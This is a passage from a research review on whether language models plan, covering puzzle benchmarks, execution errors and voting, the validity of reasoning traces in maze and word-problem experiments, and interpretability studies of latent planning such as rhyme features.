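Pushkin and Abbé use a much simpler method. They describe three patterns of checkers from which the puzzle can no longer be solved, and tell the model to make any legal move that avoids them. Nobody knows whether the models Apple tested would have done better with that rule.

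The Hanoi result is more informative because the algorithm is an actual set of instructions. One interpretation is that the models knew what to do but failed to carry it out. The other is that they had only learned to imitate the procedure, since anyone who understood something so simple could follow it indefinitely.

Sinha and colleagues favour the first reading because the models began correctly and continued for many moves. This isn't strong evidence, because a model that had memorised the six-disk solution could write the first 63 moves for eight disks without understanding the rule. A better test is whether a model can apply the rule from an arbitrary position in a tower much larger than any it can solve in one go.

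### Adding numbers from a list

Sinha and colleagues built a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user names a word, and the model has to look up its number and add it to a running total.

The first experiments used models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, which had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns. The models were also almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers, but they had trouble when they had to keep a running total at the same time.

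The models' accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on, which a constant error rate doesn't predict. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes in the history, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in the same pattern, so a history full of wrong totals makes more wrong totals likely. Very large models handled long histories well when these contained no mistakes, but mistakes still made them less accurate.

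Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were no less accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning traces didn't refer back to those answers. Reinforcement learning may also have shifted the models away from continuing a pattern and towards producing the right result.

Self-conditioning can't directly explain the Apple group's first-error data, because a list of moves contains no mistakes before the first one. The reasoning trace may contain some, since Claude often tried wrong solutions there first, but Sinha and colleagues didn't test whether mistakes in the trace have the same effect.

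They also measured how many additions a model could do in a single answer while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Ordinary models that couldn't write any working managed six at most. The reasoning models did far better:

| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied errors, at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
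| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Addition is an unusually forgiving task because the numbers can be added in any order or in groups. The researchers therefore repeated the test with multiplication of small matrices, where order matters. They again found that models could do far more steps when they wrote out their working.

These results show that a model can fail at a long task even when it doesn't have to work out the method. They don't show that the models Apple tested failed for the same reason, because those models had to work out the method themselves.

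### One move at a time

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested execution on an extremely long task, a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training. In each call, the model received a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and had to return one move and the resulting position. The system called the model repeatedly for each step until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded badly formatted answers. It also discarded answers longer than 750 tokens, because a long answer was often a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

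The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Voting made this possible. If a model makes a mistake once in 1,000 steps, which is roughly the rate Meyerson and colleagues found for short answers, its chance of getting through a million steps unaided is about 1 in $10^{456}$. With a lead of $k$ votes, and a single wrong answer competing against the right one, the chance that the wrong one wins is

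$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k}.$$

For $p = 0.999$ and $k = 3$, this is about one in a billion, so the whole run would succeed 99.9% of the time.

Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate per move, which is more relevant here than the final result, stayed about the same as they added disks, for every model they tried. This counts against the view that models can only imitate short solutions, since a random position in a 20-disk tower is unlikely to appear in training data. Given the rule, even small models could apply it in almost any position. But the researchers supplied the strategy in order to separate execution from what they call insight, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can find a method.

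Pushkin and Abbé found that the same approach works much worse in Checker Jumping. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini got each step wrong at most 8% of the time. In Checker Jumping, it was almost always right on most steps but wrong more than half the time on a few. Voting can't correct those few steps, because the wrong answer tends to win.

The results for GPT-5.2 show how odd this can look from outside. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved with one move per call. The last column is for LEAD, the full system described in the previous section:

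| Checkers of each colour | One answer per step | With voting | With LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 14 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 16 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| 17 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved nearly every puzzle that had 16 checkers of each colour and none that had 15. If we saw only the result for 15, we might conclude that the model had reached the limit of its reasoning.

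The cause was much more trivial. On two of its hardest steps, GPT-5.2 usually wrote one blue checker too many when copying a long row of them. o4-mini tended to leave out a red one. GPT-5.2 got another hard step right only half the time when it started from the position just before, but every time when it started two moves earlier. Different models also had trouble with different steps, which suggests that the steps aren't hard in themselves. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would prevent many of the errors, but they haven't tried it.

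In Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, o4-mini chose the wrong move more often than it wrote the position down incorrectly. Each disk has its own number, so there are no rows of identical symbols to miscount. The wrong moves are still failures to follow a rule given in the prompt, but they are closer to what a sceptic would mean by not understanding the procedure.

### Is there an architectural limit?

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) doubt that better training would solve the problem if it lies in execution. They think the design of language models limits how long they can keep track of an exact state, because their attention gets spread more thinly as the working gets longer.

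Their main test asks a model to turn one ordering of 8, 12 or 16 items into another by swapping neighbours. GPT-4o solved 78% of problems that needed ten swaps, 34% of those that needed 30, and under 10% beyond 50. Across 12 models, accuracy fell below half at between 19 swaps (Qwen 2.5-7B) and 31 (o3-mini). Guo and colleagues model the chance of a mistake at step $d$ as

$$\epsilon(d) = \epsilon_0 + \gamma\,\frac{d}{L},$$

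where $\epsilon_0$ is the error rate at the start, $\gamma$ measures how fast attention weakens, and $L$ is the number of steps over which a model can still use what it wrote. For GPT-4o, the fitted error rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step. Without the rise, the model would have an even chance of success at about 35 steps, but with it the number is 22.

Training Llama 3.1 8B further on 5,000 worked solutions of the shortest possible length raised its accuracy by 0.9 percentage points on problems that needed more than 20 swaps. Asking models to reason for longer helped about as little. When the models could use a program that searches for the solution, they got 76–94% right, compared with 17–42% without it.

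The evidence that the network's design causes the failures is weak. Only one small model had the extra training, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that larger models and datasets might give a different result. They calculate that a network has far more capacity than the task needs, so they attribute the failures to gradual weakening at each step. But the spreading of attention they measured accounts for only about 11% of the rise in errors, and they didn't measure what causes the rest. Their finding that wider networks last longer is based on only four models, and total parameter count explains it at least as well as width does.

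The swapping task also mixes planning with execution. Repeatedly swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order relative to the target, until none are left, always gives a shortest solution. A model that fails may not have found this rule, or may have made a mistake in following it.

Other language models have gone much further on other tasks. GPT-5 did 2,176 additions, and recent models write valid plans of several hundred steps. These numbers aren't directly comparable, since a swap may be harder than an addition, but they make it unlikely that language models in general lose track of a state after about 30 steps. Guo and colleagues could still be right that errors become more common as the working gets longer. That would fit Meyerson and colleagues' results, because a model that starts afresh at every move never has much working to look back through.

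### Do slips count against planning?

People also make mistakes in long routines, and we wouldn't take one wrong move in 255 as proof that a person can't solve the Tower of Hanoi. It seems unfair to hold models to a stricter standard.

The comparison with people is limited, and none of these studies tested them. Sinha and colleagues note that people usually get better at a task as they repeat it, whereas the models without reasoning got worse. People may also be better at noticing mistakes. A person who finds that the disk they want to move is under another one will normally stop and look for the error. The models in the Apple study submitted lists containing illegal moves, although they had plenty of room in their traces to check.

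Whether an execution error counts against a model's ability to plan also depends on what planning means. If it means producing valid plans, execution errors count in full, because one illegal move makes a plan invalid, whatever caused it. Even if the model understood the method, nobody can use the plan as written.

If planning means search, the collapse in models' performance on the Tower of Hanoi is hardly evidence about whether they can plan. The standard method follows a rule and involves no search, so a model that wrote all 1,023 moves for ten disks would only have shown that it could follow a rule for a long time. Failing at eight disks shows that a model can't follow the rule for long enough, but it doesn't show how well the model would search for a plan if it had no rule to follow.

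Accumulated slips can't explain the failures on River Crossing unless each crossing is far more error-prone than a Hanoi move. A model that made one mistake in 570 steps would almost always get through 11 crossings, but the models in the Apple study broke a rule as early as the fourth. Crossings are hard because the model has to choose who goes and check that everyone is safe. These failures are the study's strongest evidence against the models' planning, but only for the models it tested, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the same puzzle.

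## Do the written reasoning steps carry out a search?

Reasoning traces often read like a search. A model proposes a move, writes "wait", writes that the move breaks a rule, and goes back to an earlier position. In the Apple group's puzzles, Claude often wrote several wrong solutions before a right one. If a model reaches its answer through these written steps, then it is searching, and we can read the search in the trace. But a model might also write this way because people do when they work through a problem, and compute its answer in some other way.

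To tell these apart, researchers need to know whether the steps in a trace are correct and whether the answer depends on them. This is hard to check in ordinary traces because they can run to many pages of loosely worded English.

### Worked examples in Blocksworld

Before reasoning models, researchers got models to write out steps by putting worked examples in the prompt. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested whether models learn a method from such examples. In its simplest problems, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single tower in a given order, so the model only has to find the bottom block and stack the others in sequence. The examples showed towers of 2 or 3 blocks, and the test problems had 3 to 20.

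GPT-4 solved 3.8% of 261 such problems without examples and 59.3% with worked examples of exactly this kind. Its accuracy dropped quickly once the towers were taller than those in the examples, although the same method still works for taller towers. Stechly and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns and that worked examples help only when they closely resemble the problem.

The second half of that conclusion fits the results less well. Examples of the more general table rule raised GPT-4's score to 51.3%. Claude 3 Opus scored higher with these general examples (37.1%) than with the closely matched ones (24.5%).

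The drop on taller towers is better evidence, though small slips might explain some of it. Stechly and colleagues tried to rule this out with single-digit arithmetic. GPT-4 and four other models got all 118 possible one-step calculations right, but GPT-4 Turbo still failed on long expressions made of these steps. However, simplifying a long expression also requires copying the rest of it correctly at each step, and GPT-5.2's trouble with rows of checkers shows that a model can fail at copying alone.

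### Training a model on A*

Kambhampati's group then trained small models to write traces that a program could check. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues used mazes on a 30-by-30 grid and traces from A*, a standard search algorithm.

A* keeps an open list of cells that it has reached but not yet explored from. It gives each cell $n$ a score

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps taken from the start and $h(n)$ is the number of steps to the goal if there were no walls. It repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest score, closes it, and adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list. Since $h$ never overestimates the distance, A* has found a shortest route by the time it closes the goal.

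The trace has one entry for each cell that A* adds ("create") or closes, with its coordinates and the values of $g$ and $h$. With a start at (2, 1) and a goal at (5, 3), a trace might begin:

```
create 2 1 c0 c5
close 2 1 c0 c5
create 3 1 c1 c4
create 2 2 c1 c4
close 3 1 c1 c4
```

Dead ends appear in the trace too, so it is a complete record of a search.

Both models had about 380 million parameters and started from random values, so they had learned nothing before this training. Each trained on 500,000 mazes with their traces and routes. One trained only on Wilson mazes, which have exactly one route between any two cells. The other trained on grids with randomly placed walls, which can contain loops. The researchers tested both on 1,000 new mazes of each of five types. A checker replayed every trace and marked it invalid if any entry was malformed or broke A*'s rules, or if the final route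 didn't match the trace.

The first model solved 79.9% of new Wilson mazes, and 97.7% of its correct routes came with a valid trace. The second solved 56.2% of new random-wall mazes, and 81.1% of its correct routes came with a valid trace. So even a model trained only on correct traces could write an invalid trace and still give a correct route.

This happened more often on problems that needed a longer search than any in training. In a separate experiment with 50,000 Wilson mazes, the share of correct routes with valid traces fell from 87.9% at familiar lengths to 51.8% on the longest problems, and accuracy fell from 67.8% to 16.2%.

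The link between valid traces and correct routes appears to have been fairly tight at this stage, although Kambhampati's group describes it as loose. In the group's own results across all five types of maze, an invalid trace led to a correct route only about 3% of the time for the Wilson model and 10% for the random-wall model. The validity test is also strict, since a trace fails if it has one malformed entry among thousands of tokens.

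Reinforcement learning then weakened the link between valid traces and correct routes in one of the models. The random-wall model's accuracy on its own type of maze rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct routes that had valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Across the five maze types, 53% of its invalid traces were now followed by a correct route. The Wilson model showed no such change.

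This result matters because developers train commercial reasoning models in a similar way. However, some of the invalid traces could be shortened searches. The error that increased most, closing a cell that the trace had never added to the open list, rose from 18% of responses to 40%. The model may have learned to skip unnecessary entries.

### Traces from the wrong maze

Shortened searches can't explain what happened next. Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the traces in the training data, so that each maze came with the trace of a different maze but its own correct route. A model trained on these swapped traces writes out a search of some other maze and then gives a route for the one in the prompt. None of its traces were valid. The table gives the percentage of mazes solved, for four of the five types:

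| Training mazes | Training traces | Wilson | Long corridors | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls | Correct | 40.8 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls | Swapped | 45.8 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

The swapped traces worked about as well as the correct ones for the Wilson model and much better for the random-wall model. The random-wall result held when the researchers repeated the training from a different random start and when they shuffled the traces differently.

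Because a trace of another maze can't be a search of this one, the network must have found the route in some other way. The experiment doesn't establish why training on irrelevant traces worked so much better than training on routes alone. One possible explanation is that writing a trace gives the network thousands of extra passes, which it might use to compute the route while it outputs the unrelated trace. Another is that the traces provide much more text to learn from, and even another maze's trace contains information about which cells are neighbours and how far apart cells are.

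Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the consistency of the training traces matters more than their meaning. In a smaller experiment, accuracy dropped when the training data mixed correct traces with swapped ones, and recovered when nearly all the traces were swapped.

### Explanation and computation

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, use these results to argue against reading traces as a model's thoughts. They accept that traces help models get correct answers, but argue that a trace doesn't reliably explain an answer, because its steps may not logically lead to that answer even when the answer is right.

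They also deny that a longer trace means more effort on a harder problem. When they gave the Wilson model 100 grids with open space between the start and the goal, it solved only five and often kept writing until it reached its 32,000-token limit. On Wilson mazes, however, its traces were almost always longer when the A* search was longer (a rank correlation of 0.98). Trace length seems to reflect difficulty only on familiar kinds of problem.

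In an experiment by the same group, participants who couldn't check the answers themselves were more likely to accept wrong ones when they saw a reasoning trace or a summary of it. This is a good reason to check the plan itself instead of trusting the trace, whether or not the trace is part of a search.

The position is narrower than its title suggests. Kambhampati and colleagues claim only that traces don't need a meaning people can understand, not that they never have one. They exclude requests to outside tools, which have to be in a form the tool can process, so their argument would not cover the search programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote for the ARC-AGI-3 games.

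One of their arguments is weak. DeepSeek had drawn attention to R1 writing "aha", as if it had suddenly realised something. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that such a model has no internal state that could change in this way, since the only difference in its next pass is one more token to read. But one token can change everything the model writes afterwards, and experiments are needed to test whether "aha" does.

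### Problems that need the written steps

Writing before answering lets a model do more work, and on some problems the advantage is large. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, a paper that Kambhampati co-wrote, trained small models on artificial word problems, such as working out how many organs the animals in a salt marsh have. The training problems needed up to 15 operations, and some test problems needed more. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

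| Training traces | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped with another problem's trace | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The models with swapped traces or no traces had learned almost nothing that worked on the longer problems, since always answering zero would score about 15%. Here, unlike in the maze result, the trace had to be about the right problem, so irrelevant traces aren't generally as good as correct ones.

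The scrambled traces are a clearer case of a trace that doesn't validly explain the answer but still helps the model compute it. None of them passed the checker, yet scrambling the first 10% of sentences did not reduce the model's performance. The model could presumably still use the trace because the scrambled part contained the same names and numbers and the rest was intact.

Even models trained only on correct traces sometimes gave right answers after wrong steps. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% of correct answers had invalid traces. About half of those traces had no arithmetic or formatting errors, and the checker found their mistakes only by comparing them with the problem, so a person skimming them could easily miss the mistakes.

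Models trained on these word problems normally calculate only the quantities the question needs, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign that the models plan ahead. Puduppully and colleagues point out that every training question asks for the last quantity in the chain, so a model could appear selective by always working toward that one. They therefore asked about a different quantity without changing the rest of the problem.

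In problems of 20 operations, this raised the share of correct solutions that contained unnecessary steps from 0.4% to 3.7%. With more irrelevant sentences, the share rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Most of the extra steps led towards the original question. Puduppully and colleagues conclude that the apparent selectivity comes from how the questions are posed. But more than 90% of correct solutions still had no unnecessary steps, even though the model had never trained on questions like these. In most cases, the model seems to have identified what the new question required, with some interference from patterns learned in training.

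### Changing the trace in larger models

For models that write in ordinary English, researchers can change a step and see whether the answer changes. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, did this in 11 models with between 1.5 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters. They slightly altered the numbers in a step and asked the model for its answer immediately afterwards. They repeated the test with the numbers in all the earlier steps altered too, in case those steps contained the same information. If $s$ is the step, $C$ is the text before it, $s'$ and $C'$ are the altered versions and $y$ is the model's original answer, the step's score is

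$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|P(y \mid C, s) - P(y \mid C, s')\big| + \big|P(y \mid C', s) - P(y \mid C', s')\big|\Big).$$

On problems from the MATH collection, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps scored 0.005 or less, so altering them changed the probability of the answer by at most one percentage point in either test. For the smaller Qwen3.6-35B, the share was nearly 60%. Some of these steps were checks of earlier work that the model apparently did not use.

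At least some of the other steps did affect the answers. Zhao and colleagues removed steps from the traces of a 120-billion-parameter model and had it answer from the rest. The model kept most of its accuracy without the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but lost accuracy quickly without the highest-scoring ones.

A step with a low score may still have contributed to the answer. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that models can often recover the correct answer after losing an important step, because other steps repeat the information. Asking for an answer immediately also misses any step that affects the answer through what the model would have written next. For example, "Let me try the other boat first" has no effect on the answer until the model tries that boat.

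In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured this delayed effect in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. For each sentence in a trace, they had the model continue 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it. They then compared the final answers from the two sets, counting continuations in the second set only if the model had replaced the sentence with one that meant something different.

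Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or backtracked changed the final answers more than calculations did. When the researchers instead forced an immediate answer, as Zhao and colleagues do, calculations appeared to matter most. Both results make sense if choosing an approach largely determines the calculations that follow.

This is the most direct evidence here that written steps can carry out a search. In a search, choosing to follow or abandon a branch should affect the result. But the study covered only 20 traces on ten mathematics problems, chosen from those the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. On a problem that the model nearly always solves, no single sentence could change the answer much.

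Replacing a sentence once may also underestimate its effect. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that models often write a deleted idea again later in the trace. This makes the original sentence look unimportant, even though the idea may recur because the model's reasoning depends on it.

### When a written search helps

A search that helps on one kind of problem can hurt on another. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) trained existing language models to judge whether statements in formal logic are true. Some models wrote a proof first and others answered immediately. The training proofs came from a backtracking search and included its failed attempts. They trained each model on statements with shorter proofs and tested it on statements with longer ones.

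Writing the proof generally helped on varied statements that needed few steps, but it hurt on similar statements that needed many. The largest gap was on versions of the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must hold at least two), where a 7-billion-parameter model that answered immediately did about 50 percentage points better than one that wrote the proof first. The models that wrote proofs generally made fewer wrong judgements, but on long problems they often did not finish them.

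Tong and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a much simpler network that had to decide whether one symbol leads to another along a chain. To handle chains twice as long, the network had to be about twice as wide if it answered directly, but four times as wide if it wrote out the chain first. They attribute this to the longer text, which makes the relevant part harder to pick out. However, as the number of separate chains grew, direct answers became less accurate on unfamiliar distances, while answers given after writing out the chain did not.

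These results fit the view that long traces fail in execution, but they don't show that direct answers are better for planning. The task has only two possible answers, so a model might do well by noticing a pattern common in true statements, as in Kambhampati's example of random logic puzzles. A valid plan of 50 actions is much harder to guess. The models also copied a fixed style of proof, whereas reasoning models develop their own traces during reinforcement learning and could learn to write shorter ones.

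### Do the maze results apply to large models?

Valmeekam and colleagues also tried their maze experiment on Qwen3-8B, a model that had already trained on ordinary text. They trained it further on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the A* traces written as English sentences. The table gives the percentage of mazes solved:

| Further training | Wilson | Long corridors | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes only | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
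| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

They call these results largely consistent with those from the small models, partly because the model trained on swapped traces did far better than Qwen before the extra training. But the fairer comparison is with the model trained on routes alone, and swapped traces gave no advantage over it on any of these mazes. Correct traces helped a lot in the mazes with long corridors, where every correct route came with a valid trace. The most surprising finding from the small models therefore mostly disappeared. Valmeekam and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen mazes before, which would explain why it did so well without traces.

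The weaker finding did carry over. Even after training on correct traces, Qwen produced valid traces for only 33.7% of its correct routes through the caves. The stronger finding also has some support outside mazes. Kambhampati and colleagues report that Llama and Qwen models answered questions better after training on incorrect traces than on correct ones.

Puduppully and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about the leading models from small ones trained on a single artificial task. A large model's traces also differ from swapped ones because they are clearly about the problem. When Gemini 3.1 Pro identified Sokoban behind random names, for example, it was using the structure of the problem. But this doesn't show that its plan depended on the trace. To find out, researchers would have to edit the trace and see whether the plan changed, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic don't release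 their models' raw traces.

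## Is there planning inside the network?

Anyone who has the weights of an open model can record all of its activations, which are the numbers the network computes to produce each token. Each layer produces a long list of them for each token. Researchers have searched the activations from early in an answer for signs of what comes later.

### Predicting a later word

The obvious method is to train a probe, a small classifier that uses only the activations at one point in the text to predict a word the model will write later. If its predictions are accurate, the activations contain information about that word, and several groups have taken this as a sign of planning.

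Hanna and Ameisen object, using the example of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. When the model writes 2, a probe could easily learn that 8 will come three numbers later, because each number determines the ones after it. But the model only has to add 2 each time, so it doesn't need to represent 8 until it is about to write it.

Hanna and Ameisen also tested a real case, in which earlier researchers had found that a probe could predict which animal a model would introduce in the next sentence of a story. They got similar results with Llama 3 8B, where the probe's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.6–0.7. They then replaced the activations at the end of one prompt, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If these activations held the model's choice, the swap should have changed the animal to match. It did so less than 10% of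 the time in every model they tried, and in most cases the original animal still appeared. The rest of the sentence wasn't specific to the animal either. For example, "fox" could be replaced with "cat" in "a small, curious fox darted into the garage".

The swap isn't a perfect test, because the model could still derive the same animal from the rest of the original prompt. But in that case, the model didn't depend on what the probe had read.

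### Changing the activations

An intervention like this swap can show whether the model uses the information that a probe finds. Interventions are more informative when researchers know what they are changing, which is difficult with raw activations because each number is involved in many concepts. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a transcoder, that re-expresses part of the computation as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each entry, or feature, tends to be active for one recognisable thing, such as the word "rabbit" or the end of a line of verse. Researchers can set a feature to zero or to several times its usual value, then let the model continue writing.

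Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning in terms of such changes. A model plans if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write that word, at least two tokens later.
2. Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write something beforehand that makes the word fit.

The second condition rules out many trivial cases. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" after "is". But the model would have written "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation didn't influence the word leading up to "Austin".

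### The carrot and the rabbit

The best-known evidence of latent planning comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line before choosing a rhyme. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which differs from the original line starting at the fourth word. They traced that word in the original, "like", back to the "rabbit" features, which had activated features for making comparisons. This meets both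 conditions, since the representation affected the last word and the words leading up to it.

They also suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and boosted a "green" feature from another poem, testing one token position at a time. This changed the final word only when they did it at the line break.

In a test on 25 poems, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. Some of these lines led up to the word well, such as "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit", but others hardly did, such as "who tried to be helpful and green", a line about a bot named Claude. This result is therefore better evidence of forward planning than of backward planning.

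Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not have planned in the others, or the transcoder may have missed the features. They say their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes. The couplet shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme but not how often it does. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because the model and the transcoder are private.

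### "An accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen studied open Qwen-3 models in five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their simplest test uses a sentence about someone who handles financial records, where the model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Another test begins "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", and the next word should be "is" because one dog remains.

All the models nearly always wrote "a" where it was correct. The two smallest wrote "a" every time, and only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The smaller models could often work out the upcoming answer. In the dog problems, some subtracted correctly but wrote "there are 1 dog".

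To find out whether the models used the later word, the researchers located the features for "accountant", or whatever the word was, that were active just before the article. They did two things with them:

- Where a model had succeeded, they set the features to zero. This made the correct "an" less likely.
- Where a model had failed, they multiplied the features by five. This made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which often got it wrong by themselves.

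Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a", presumably because "a" is the more common article and the model writes it by default. Boosting the same number of randomly chosen features didn't help.

One objection is that the "accountant" feature might directly raise the score of "an", without an intermediate step from the noun to its article. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the feature while holding all other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, so a good part of the influence must pass through other features, including some that promote "a" or "an" in general. A second objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as one long word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where they found the same kind of mechanism.

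These are real cases of latent planning, but the plans are only about two words long. The ability was also inconsistent. A similar test with the Spanish articles "el" and "la" mostly failed because few features for the upcoming noun were active. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models learn to plan piecemeal, with a separate circuit for each task that is common enough in training to justify one. A classical planner, by contrast, applies one method to any domain.

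### Rhymes in other models

Hanna and Ameisen then looked for longer plans in 985 couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, but usually without much planning. It began the second line freely. Near the end, features that detect an approaching line ending led it to retrieve from the first line the sound it had to match.

To test both conditions, the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from the original second line and from the altered one, and had the model complete each while they still steered it towards the new rhyme. The model was about equally likely to produce the new rhyme in both cases, so the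 earlier words of the altered line led up to that rhyme no better than those of the original. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a particular word became active slightly early, such as the one for "night" before the phrase "in the night", but even the largest model seldom planned further ahead.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen-3 models, and reached a different conclusion. They calculated the average difference in activations between first lines ending in one rhyme and those ending in another, then added it to the model's activations while it read a new first line. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

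They then deleted the first line and the final word, stopped steering, and had the model complete what was left. In every model, second lines written without steering led to the intended rhyme more often than chance, and lines written under steering generally led to the new rhyme about as often. This is a better test of backward planning than Hanna and Ameisen's, because only the line's remaining words can produce the rhyme. When the model is still being pushed towards a rhyme, that push could hide a modest effect of the wording.

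However, steering worked reliably across the models only at the last word of the first line. Changing the representation there is a lot like changing the word. A poet who had to rhyme with "height" instead of "wing" would write a different line, even without choosing its last word in advance. So the experiment shows that the required sound influences the whole line, but not that the model has already picked an ending.

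The line break is more informative because it has no sound of its own, so anything the model stores there about the rhyme must come from its processing of the earlier text. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested the line break in models of up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe there could predict the coming rhyme well. But when Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with another rhyme, only one of the three models changed its rhyme to match. The other two continued to rely on the last word of the first line. As in the counting example, these two models had information at the line break that they didn't use.

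| Model | Effect of altering the activations at the line break |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Lines ended with the injected word 70% of the time (Lindsey and colleagues) |
| Gemma 3 27B | New rhyme up to 63% of the time (Ma and Rui) |
| Gemma 2 9B | Slightly less effective than altering the last word of the first line (Maar and colleagues) |
| Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B | Almost none (Ma and Rui) |
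| Small models, 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters | New rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 without the change (Jacopin) |

The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 78%. But factors other than model size also matter, since a 9-billion-parameter model used the line break and a 70-billion-parameter model didn't.

The last row is from *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), which also shows how an intervention can mislead. Boosting a rhyme word at the line break strongly affected the small models, but it made that word the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples. The rhyme at the end stayed the same. An experimenter who checked only whether the word appeared would have counted these as successes. Jacopin regards the result as a limit on where the Anthropic finding applies, not a refutation, because both the models and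 the transcoders were much smaller than Anthropic's.

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani, Watts and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma 2 2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so this model seems to have improvised.

The same small model did sometimes plan when it wrote code. In one task, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which required a "1" eight tokens after a certain comma. Suppressing a feature for "1" before the comma made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed its tests.

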